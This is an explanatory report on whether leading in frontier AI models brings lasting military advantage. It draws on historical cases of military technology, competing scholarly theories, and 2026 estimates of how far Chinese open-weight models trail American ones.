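# Does leading in frontier AI bring lasting military and security advantage?

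## What is an AI lead, and what would count as a security advantage?

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are general-purpose models, very large programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, code and images, and can then write software, summarise reports, describe a photograph or look for flaws in a computer network. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. The firms that build the strongest ones, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and many officials in Washington assume that this will make the United States more secure. Other governments have made the same connection. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and China published a national strategy that year aiming for a first-mover advantage, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence,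 International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

The main reason for doubt is that close substitutes for the best American models are free to download. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations into one score, the Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026 the top four models on the index were all American, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for anyone to download, as Europa Press reported in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, and it requires very large products to display the model's name. Neither condition would apply to an army that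 runs the model for itself.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models can fairly be called a close substitute for the leading American models at writing software, but they are less close at breaking into networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Kimi came first when Artificial Analysis ran the same test. Across all nine of Artificial Analysis's evaluations, however, Kimi scored 46 in October and Opus scored 58. The gap in hacking was wider still last summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models, describes an attack on a simulated company network in which Kimi K3, the previous version, reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5.

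### Models, weights and computing power

A developer trains a model by passing data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and correcting them repeatedly until the output is good. Running the model, or inference, means putting new questions to it with the weights fixed. Both take computing power, or compute, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips. Horowitz pointed out that running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. That holds for a single question, but a military that uses a model to read sensor data around the clock needs a great deal of compute for as long as it does so.

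The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, sells access and can withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. They can also modify them, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). The developer cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), which is far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army Cyber Institute argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that although a model may be free, every organization still needs the means to use it.

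Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the supply of free substitutes depends partly on the Chinese government, which has not settled its policy. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and, in his next point, for security and control (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

The state whose developers have the strongest models is the leader, and any state or group that obtains similar models later is a follower. The model lag is how much later the follower obtains them. Estimates range from about three months for open-weight models in general (Dotterrer) to eight months for one Chinese model, which CAISI measured in the spring of 2026. Followers close the gap by reading published research, building on open weights, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the same abilities.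 The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party write in a joint November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that major Chinese developers distilled stronger models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

The debate also draws repeatedly on the economic idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, the computer or AI. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) lists three features of such a technology: it keeps improving, it has many kinds of use in many industries, and its benefits come only after other technologies change around it. Aircraft engines kept improving too, but they are not general-purpose because they power little besides aircraft. The need for surrounding changes delays the benefits. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved very little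 energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. An army that buys access to a frontier model and changes nothing else may similarly gain little.

### Five steps from a model to a strategic result

A strong model does not improve a state's security while it sits on a company's servers. Five things have to happen before it does, and a lead can be lost at any of these steps.

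1. A firm builds the model. The lead shrinks as soon as someone elsewhere has an equivalent. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself; five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from the same company, found similarly strong abilities in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

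2. The firm's government gets to use it. Private developers can decline. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and one of the best in the world, refused to work with military organisations.

3. Armed forces and agencies adopt it. Adoption is the process by which an organisation or economy puts a technology to regular, effective use, and inventors can be bad at it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned it into a mobile airfield.

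4. Operations improve. Staff may use a model every day at headquarters while the fighting goes on as before. Ships and forward bases often have poor connections or none, and Dotterrer points out that a model which performs brilliantly in a Virginia data centre is irrelevant to them if it cannot run on the hardware they carry.

5. The improvement changes a war, a deterrent or a bargain. Machine guns helped attackers when only one side had them. Once both sides did, and had barbed wire as well, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War.

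Evidence of success at one step is only weak evidence of success at the next. A high benchmark score is evidence that a firm has built a strong model. Faster targeting is evidence that operations have improved, but a state with better operations can still fail to get the settlement it went to war for. An AI lead can also add to military power without passing through the middle steps of the chain. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology raises productivity across the economy, and so increases the quantity of equipment a state can produce for war, even if its military never uses the technology.

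### What counts as an advantage

People on both sides of this argument often confuse claims that need separate evidence, most commonly by treating a gain in capability as an advantage over rivals. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move and mass troops faster than before, which was a large absolute gain. But merchants everywhere wanted fast freight, so dense networks were built around the world, and Horowitz concludes that countries found it hard to sustain an edge in railways themselves. Similarly, if two rival air forces both use AI to sort drone footage in half the time, both are better off but the balance between them barely changes. Each does gain an advantage over a third party that has no such tool. Absolute gains can also be worth having without any advantage over rivals. A hospital that finds and repairs flaws in its software is safer even if every hospital in a hostile country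 has done the same.

A lead can last even if the follower soon matches each new ability. If a follower is always six months behind, the leader has each ability to itself for only six months, but it also has the better model for as long as the gap holds. Whether that amounts to a durable advantage depends on how much the latest six months of progress matter in practice. The lead is worth little if a six-month-old model is good enough for the task, but it could be worth a lot if a contest such as finding software flaws rewards whoever has the slightly better tool. A short advantage may also be enough if a state uses it in time. Every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them well, and it won its wars against Austria and France before the others had adapted.

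Military advantage also does not guarantee security, because a state could lead in every capability and still be less safe than before. A state that arms to feel safer may frighten its rivals into arming too, which leaves it with stronger forces but in more danger. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Horowitz expects AI to produce one whether it spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, governments will hurry for fear of a gap they cannot close. If it spreads quickly, they will race to keep up. AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders have no way to observe a rival's progress with algorithms comparable to watching it build an aircraft carrier, so they tend to assume the worst. AI could also destabilize a nuclear crisis through its effect on early warning and rapid targeting.

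A country can lead in AI models without leading in their use. In 1940 the Germans, the French and the British all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out how to use them together in battle. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing still funds research but puts much of its effort into cheap, downloadable models for the rest of the world to adopt, on the view that the dominant power may not be the one with the most powerful model. The two House committees found that American companies were among the customers for these Chinese models.

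How long a leader's armed forces have an AI capability before a follower's do depends on the lag between their models and the difference between their adoption times. Suppose the follower obtains a given level of capability *L* months after the leader. The leader's armed forces need *a* months to put it to regular use, and the follower's need *b*. The leader then has the capability in service *L* + *b* − *a* months before the follower. If the model lag is six months and adoption times are equal, the leader keeps the six-month lead that its firms gave it, however slow both militaries are. But if the leader takes 24 months and the follower 12, the follower has the capability in service six months earlier. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that both sides end up using the model equally well, which they may not. It also treats one level of capability at a time, while a leader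 that fields late may field something newer.

### Three positions

One camp holds that the lead lasts or compounds. It argues that the leader has more compute, more money and a deeper industry, so it can build the next model first, and that strong models speed up work on their successors. Some in this camp think a large enough lead could become decisive. A second camp holds that copying erodes the lead, because research is public, model weights can be downloaded and followers can learn from the leader's outputs. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground this way. A third camp holds that the advantage goes to whoever adopts AI best, whether leader or follower.

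Many writers combine these views. Dotterrer argues that because ideas spread within months, the country that fields them fastest wins the race. Ding and Dafoe also care about adoption but are closer to the first camp, because they argue that a military can fully exploit a general-purpose technology only if it can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, and that laggards do not inevitably catch up. For Horowitz, the answer depended on facts that nobody had in 2018. If military AI grew out of commercial products, it would spread fast and leave little reward for being first. If it needed secret military research, or more compute than most countries could afford, early adopters would keep their edge. He was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task, and his condition about compute is now partly met, because only a few firms can train a frontier model but anyone with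 the hardware to run them can get the weights of its nearest rivals for free.

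## Have past leaders in military technology kept their advantage?

Leads in military technology have lasted anywhere from a few years to several decades, even for the same country. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and no rival had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20 in 2017. Scholars disagree about why some leads last so much longer than others, and their explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

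### Nuclear weapons, stealth and precision

American strategy in the 1950s depended on a lead in nuclear weapons. The United States had cut its armed forces by about 85 percent by 1947, and the Soviet Union had not made similar cuts. Rather than rebuild a wartime army, Washington threatened "massive retaliation" with nuclear weapons. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, the threat was credible because the United States had a large advantage in nuclear forces that could reach their targets, but it lost credibility in the 1960s as the Soviet arsenal grew. The Soviet Union could weaken the threat without matching the American arsenal, as long as it had enough weapons to make an American attack too dangerous.

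A barrier that stops most countries from acquiring a military technology can fail to stop the leader's main rival. Spies can pass on the design of a nuclear bomb, but making the highly enriched uranium or plutonium for it takes large industrial plants. This requirement has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. It did little to hold back the Soviet Union, which had enough industry to build the plants and, as Horowitz notes, stole the technology.

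In the 1970s and 1980s the United States looked for a non-nuclear way to stop a massed Soviet tank attack. It developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft, better sensors and networks to connect them. In 1991 an American-led coalition used them together against Iraq's army, which followed the Soviet model, and drove it out of Kuwait after 100 hours of ground fighting, with very few coalition losses. The same approach quickly beat Iraq's regular army in 2003 but was much less useful against the insurgency that followed.

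Rivals copied some of these technologies and worked around the rest. China adopted many of them but focused on keeping American aircraft carriers away from its coast. Russia gave nuclear weapons a larger role, and Iran and North Korea invested in missiles, cyber capabilities and electronic warfare. Nobody copied stealth quickly, but Horowitz calls it an outlier, uniquely hard to copy among military technologies of the past few centuries, so it is a poor guide to how long the next lead will last. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will have no comparable lead in drones or AI, because affordable versions of both are already reaching smaller states and armed groups.

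These cases are also biased toward technologies that worked, since people mostly study those. The United States gained nothing on the battlefield from being ahead in rail guns, which fire projectiles with electromagnetic force. The US Navy spent about $500 million on them over fifteen years, and officials called them revolutionary. But the barrels wore out too quickly, and ships could not supply enough power for a useful rate of fire. The Navy cancelled the program in 2021.

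### Why Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers

Horowitz explains the different outcomes with his theory of adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility a military needs to take up an innovation. The money needed depends on what each unit costs and whether the underlying technology is sold commercially or exists only for military use. The flexibility needed depends on how far the innovation would disrupt what a force sees as its main job, or lower the status of the force's leaders. When an innovation is cheap and fits the existing organisation, everyone takes it up and the first mover's edge is short. If it is expensive, rich countries keep it to themselves for longer. If it requires a force to reorganise, the country that was ahead may fail to adopt it.

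Horowitz defines an innovation as a change in how a force fights, so a new machine does not count until the organisation changes around it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but by this definition the Japanese and American navies were the innovators, because they used it as a mobile airfield. The Royal Navy was slow to make this change because it was the best in the world with battleships, and its senior officers knew and were comfortable with them. The Japanese and American navies were rising powers with less invested in battleships, so they found it easier to imagine a fleet that did not depend on them.

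Knowing the right way to use a carrier was not enough. The Soviet Union tried for decades to develop carrier warfare and failed. The Chinese navy had worked on it for two decades by 2018 and was only starting to become competent. A navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate all of this with the rest of the fleet, and few countries could afford a carrier at all. Britain therefore lost its early lead to navies that were better at reorganising, while the United States kept its lead for generations once it had reorganised.

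Horowitz's theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. He concedes that arguments about a military's culture can be circular, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt an innovation until it has tried. He also built the theory for mature innovations, and in 2018 he thought no military had yet used AI in a way that would count as a mature innovation.

That is why he offered two scenarios for AI instead of a forecast. In the commercial scenario, first-mover gains are small. The contest is less like the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes, and more like the late nineteenth century, when many countries competed in steel and chemicals. Since no country could stay ahead on quality for long, militaries would compete on quantity and on how well they planned their use of the technology.

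In the other scenario, militaries find that commercial AI does not do what they need. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed may have no civilian equivalent. Even image recognition, which has civilian versions, needs protection against jamming, hacking and deception before it is fit for battle. A rival would have to steal such a system or work out its principles by watching it operate. The first mover would gain a large advantage, and any major power that failed to adapt would stand to lose a great deal.

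Both scenarios could come true at once. Today's frontier models are commercial products, and close substitutes for them have spread as Horowitz's commercial scenario implies. The systems that armed forces build on these models may still be hard to copy. A country could lead by a few months in models and by several years in the systems that use them.

### Why stolen blueprints are not enough

Horowitz treats stealth as an exception, but the defence researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli think it is typical of advanced modern weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, they argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was a century ago, despite globalisation and the internet. A country needs an advanced industrial and scientific base before the design of a modern fighter is of much use to it. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learned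 it through practice and it is not in any document. In an essay for War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." This knowledge is spread across many engineers and technicians, so recruiting one does not help much.

Tiny mistakes can cause a modern weapon to fail catastrophically, Mauro Gilli said in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*. His examples include impurities in a turbine blade, small changes in the chemistry of a rubber seal, and too much chloroform in the water that workers use to rinse a weld. Even a perfect part can corrode because of its electrical interaction with the part next to it. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) explains that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable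 in a fighter with only one engine.

Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers that tried to copy the leading weapon of their day. Before the First World War, Germany built big-gun battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British naval superiority. A century later, China struggled to match American fighters. The Gillis chose China because anyone who thinks imitation is quick would expect it to catch up easily. It had enormous foreign investment and trade, and it relied extensively on industrial and cyber espionage. By 2019 it had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. The Gillis do not rule out China catching up, but they argue that it would take a long time however much the government wanted it.

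The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that states would not need export controls if technical barriers were high enough to stop copying. It also points out that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy weapons it cannot build.

Drones have since become a larger problem for their argument. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away. He explained that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed a communications infrastructure that most countries lacked. By the summer of 2023 both armies in Ukraine were using drones to find targets for their artillery, and in 2026 Scharre described cheap drones as a way for weaker adversaries to hit American rear areas. Most of these drones are far simpler than the large military aircraft that dominated the earlier debate. The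 Gillis may well have been right that large military drones are hard to copy, but rivals did not need to copy them to use drones in these ways.

The argument is also weaker for AI models, because a thief can copy software whole. With enough computing power, a spy who steals a model's weights can run it as well as its developer can, without the tacit skill that went into training it. Stealing the drawings for a jet engine still leaves the work of building one. Horowitz used the Reaper, a remotely piloted American armed drone, to show how much can depend on software alone. An autonomous Reaper would look identical from the outside because only its software would differ.

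Much of what surrounds the model is still too complex to copy easily. A country that copies a model does not gain the ability to train the next one, so it stays behind unless it keeps copying or learns to do the research itself. It also needs advanced chips, and making them takes the kind of precise, experience-based manufacturing that the Gillis describe. A model inside a weapon has to work with sensors, radios and flight controls, and Mauro Gilli's list of catastrophic mistakes includes coding errors in flight software. Copying should therefore close a gap quickly in work that a model can do on an ordinary server, such as finding software flaws or reading intercepted messages, but much more slowly in autonomous fighter aircraft.

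### Electricity, submarines and the Russian army

Ding and Dafoe doubt that we can learn much about who will benefit from a general-purpose technology from the copying of a single machine. For example, a military that buys one electric generator has not electrified. Their argument is about civilian industry, but they test it on how electricity spread through armed forces between the mid-nineteenth century and the end of the First World War.

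Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns, but not the decisive weapon that people at the time expected. One writer in 1896 predicted that electric rays, which never appeared, would revolutionise warfare, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Even the dreadnought, which the Gillis use as their example of a weapon that a rival could copy, needed electrical communications and range finders to aim its heavy guns at long distance. British radio intelligence helped to defeat German submarines in the First World War. The effect on factories may have mattered as much as these military uses. Electrification made mass production possible, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

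Militaries took decades to make full use of electrical technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would reduce their authority on their own ships. Ding and Dafoe date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, more than seventy years after the first practical generators.

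Militaries depended on civilian industry throughout this period because most of the money and talent was there. An electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month before the First World War, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts even as civilian industry moved to alternating current. It eventually switched because running a separate system cost too much.

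Russia's military suffered from the lack of a strong domestic electrical industry. It sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. It built excellent electric mines, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its specialists. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers for critical components such as high-voltage transformers. The First World War cut off those imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from poorly protected communications and captured 100,000 men. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

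Russia was also poorer than Britain and may have had more conservative officers, so it might have fallen behind in any new technology. Ding and Dafoe check this by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period and also changed naval warfare, but had few civilian uses and needed only a small group of specialists. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, which suggests that poverty and conservatism don't explain the whole gap. Russia began the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer. Its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there in total.

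The comparison is clever, but Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. The submarine is also an imperfect control because, as they mention, Russia depended on Germany for its stronger submarine engines. The result is even harder to apply to the United States and China, since Russia in 1914 had a weak electrical industry, whereas China has a large AI industry. The outcome would then depend on how well each military can draw on its country's companies and engineers. Ding and Dafoe cite a 2013 book for the view that these links were weak in Chinese information technology. If China has strengthened them since, the theory is less favourable to the United States.

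### What skilled opponents do to new weapons

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2006) that victory in land warfare depends chiefly on force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment, rather than on technology. Since about 1900, firepower has been so lethal that troops who move in the open in large groups die. By 1918 armies had worked out a response, which Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, move in small independent units and fire to keep the enemy's heads down, while commanders hold reserves and defend in depth. An army that does this well is much less exposed even to twenty-first-century weapons. Many armies cannot manage it, because it is complicated and has political and social drawbacks.

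New technology therefore becomes steadily more deadly against armies that have not mastered the modern system, but makes little difference between two armies that have. Before the 1991 Gulf War, most forecasts of American casualties were too high by more than a factor of ten. Biddle argues that this was because assessments based on equipment overestimate armies that are well equipped but badly handled, as Iraq's was. More generally, he claims that the standard measures of military capability predict the outcomes of wars no better than a coin flip.

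Biddle tested his theory against its competitors using two battles in which equipment and numbers should have made the outcome clear. By the usual measures, conditions strongly favoured the defenders in the German offensive of March 1918 and the attackers in Operation Goodwood, the British attack in Normandy in July 1944. The attack succeeded in 1918 and the defence succeeded in 1944, which fitted Biddle's predictions much better than those of the competing theories. He also simulated a Gulf War tank battle on a computer, changing the technology and the tactics one step at a time, and again found support for his theory.

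Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). The war's heavy tank losses had a precedent, since Germany lost 113 percent of its starting tank force in 1943 alone. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, which many observers took as proof that the tank was obsolete. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, had inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Troops on both sides had adapted by dispersing and hiding, and Russia routinely jammed the satellite signals that guided American-made HIMARS rockets.

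Biddle reads these figures as slow evolution, though eight casualties per hundred rounds is more than double the rate of the Second World War. The estimate also depends on the Ukrainian government's count of Russian casualties and covers the war only up to August 2023. More fundamentally, *Military Power* is about conventional fighting for territory on land, and excludes naval war, guerrilla war, nuclear war and the bombing of civilian targets. Biddle's theory therefore explains little about cyber operations, where soldiers cannot take cover and where an AI lead may matter most.

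### What the theories predict for AI

Adoption-capacity theory predicts that militaries will adopt AI more slowly when it threatens existing jobs and ranks. In one of Horowitz's examples, all of them American, Project Maven used AI to sort through drone video. It disturbed no high-status profession and was comparatively easy to introduce. The Navy, meanwhile, passed over an armed drone that could fly from carriers and bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed jets. If the theory is right, the first military to reorganise around large numbers of autonomous weapons will probably be one with less invested in pilots and expensive aircraft. If the US Air Force reorganised this way first, and with little resistance, that would be evidence against the theory.

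The Gillis' argument implies that a follower with a copied model will soon match what the leader's model can do on a server but remain years behind in complex weapons. The argument would be weakened if a country with a weak aerospace industry obtained a strong model and then fielded autonomous aircraft as good as America's within a year or two. The prediction could also be correct but irrelevant if a follower won with cheaper weapons.

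Ding and Dafoe expect no single AI weapon to be decisive. They predict larger gains in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and expect militaries with access to many competent AI engineers to gain more than those with a few star researchers. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, slow adoption could last until around the 2050s, since the current wave of AI began in the early 2010s. This timing is the easiest of their claims to test, because a large and general change in military effectiveness before 2035 would count heavily against it. They mention some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have produced benefits sooner than older ones. AI may do so even sooner because, unlike electricity, it can write much of the software needed to adopt it.

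Biddle's theory implies that AI will produce lopsided victories over armies that cannot disperse and hide, but make only a modest difference between skilled opponents. Any advantage from a new AI system should also shrink as the other side adapts. Evidence against the theory would be a war in which one side used better AI to keep taking ground with few losses, long after a competent enemy had had time to adapt.

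Horowitz disagrees most clearly with Ding and Dafoe about what happens when two rivals have similar models. In Horowitz's commercial scenario, the military gap between them narrows as the technology spreads. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to persist, or even widen, if one military has much better access to its country's engineers and companies. To tell who is right, an observer would have to count how many units on each side use AI regularly and for how many different tasks.

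## How long does a lead in AI models last?

Most recent estimates put the model lag at between four and eight months, far shorter than the American leads in nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft. However, the estimates measure different things. A follower can also stay six months behind while the gap in capabilities keeps growing.

### Estimates of the model lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model always had the top score, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

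The American government's testing centre, CAISI, runs its own tests on individual Chinese models and looks for the American model with the most similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Beijing company's model, which was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same kind of comparison for hacking ability, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises its first public results.

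| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
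| AISI, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

The three-month figure covers the period up to October 2025, though people still quote it as current. The open-weight lag was slightly longer in the first five months of 2026. In hacking, the lag shrank from the six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. For each day of its study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient because a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch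 required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

The average gap in 2026 was eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Measured by how long the leaders took to make the same gain, the followers look further behind than Epoch's headline figure suggests.

Public tests also tend to understate how far followers trail, because developers can train their models with those tests in mind. Epoch notes that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly for this reason. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On a public set of school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97%. Nearly every strong model gets full marks on these problems, so they cannot reveal a gap. On PortBench, a private test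 in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

Outsiders cannot easily check a private test, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls. But Epoch, which has no such connection, reports the same weakness on private tests, and this makes CAISI's result easier to believe.

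The true lag may also be longer because American developers sometimes don't release their best systems, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April. It completed 57% of the steps in a test of building working attacks on a browser component, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese developers may have stronger unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies knows the lag between the best systems on each side.

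Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum traces the figure to Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and says the gap was 17% in 2023. There is no simple way to convert a percentage gap on a popularity ranking into a lead in months. Many of the questions people ask are also easy enough for both models to answer well, which would make the gap look small even if one model were much better at hard tasks.

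### What Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro changed

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its results reopened the argument. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. A hacking test by UK AISI and CAISI soon supported the warning. K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

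Moonshot followed K3 in October with K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training rather than a model built from scratch (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). On launch day it appeared to have almost closed the gap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gave its Intelligence Index score as 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of three other leading American models. The lower score of 46 puts it 12 points behind Opus. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) also gives a gap of 11 to 12 points in December, but does not explain the change. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader at six points in April.

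With K3.1 Pro, the April gap therefore either halved or doubled, depending on which score is right. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model on a newer measure, the Progress Index. The lower Intelligence Index score is probably more reliable, because the higher one dates from launch day. Even so, the lag is less certain at the end of 2026 than it was in the spring.

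### How followers catch up

Captain Dotterrer's essay for the Modern War Institute argues that the lag is short because nobody can hoard the ideas behind AI. Researchers share them openly, posting nearly 45,000 AI papers on the main preprint server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. The chips for AI are also commercial goods sold around the world, unlike enriched uranium.

Dotterrer's examples of open publication include the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the use of human feedback in training, both from 2022 or earlier. The leading American developers have since become more secretive. Epoch's data list the training compute of most recent closed models as unknown but include usable estimates for many Chinese open-weight models. A follower can no longer learn everything it needs from American papers, so the other ways of catching up matter more now.

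Researchers carry unpublished methods when they change jobs. Dotterrer reports that the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. But researchers moved between countries less than before, so much of China's gain probably came from people who stayed there. DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled the best American models in January 2025, had about 200 authors. Nearly all had attended Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. Tighter American visa rules would have done little to stop a team like that.

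Open weights save followers much of the work of training a model. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved versions within weeks. A Google engineer wrote in an internal memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." DeepSeek later combined Western techniques in R1, and other Chinese companies built on its work within months.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, works even when the stronger model is closed. It lets a follower skip part of the expensive process of discovering patterns in raw data. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason for the narrowing gap. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent about $600 to give a small model much of a stronger model's ability to follow instructions. That figure understates the full cost, because they started from a Meta model that had cost about $82,000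 to train.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. American developers have a commercial reason to emphasise it, and Chinese developers have a reason to deny it. A developer that only distils another's model cannot overtake it, and its own model may learn little about tasks that the source model refuses to do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. One plausible reason is that American developers block many hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to learn from.

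Theft is the only one of these channels that can close the whole gap at once, even before the developer has released its model.

### Are the Chinese developers still sharing?

Much of this copying by third countries depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. So far the strongest companies still do, most recently Moonshot AI with *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

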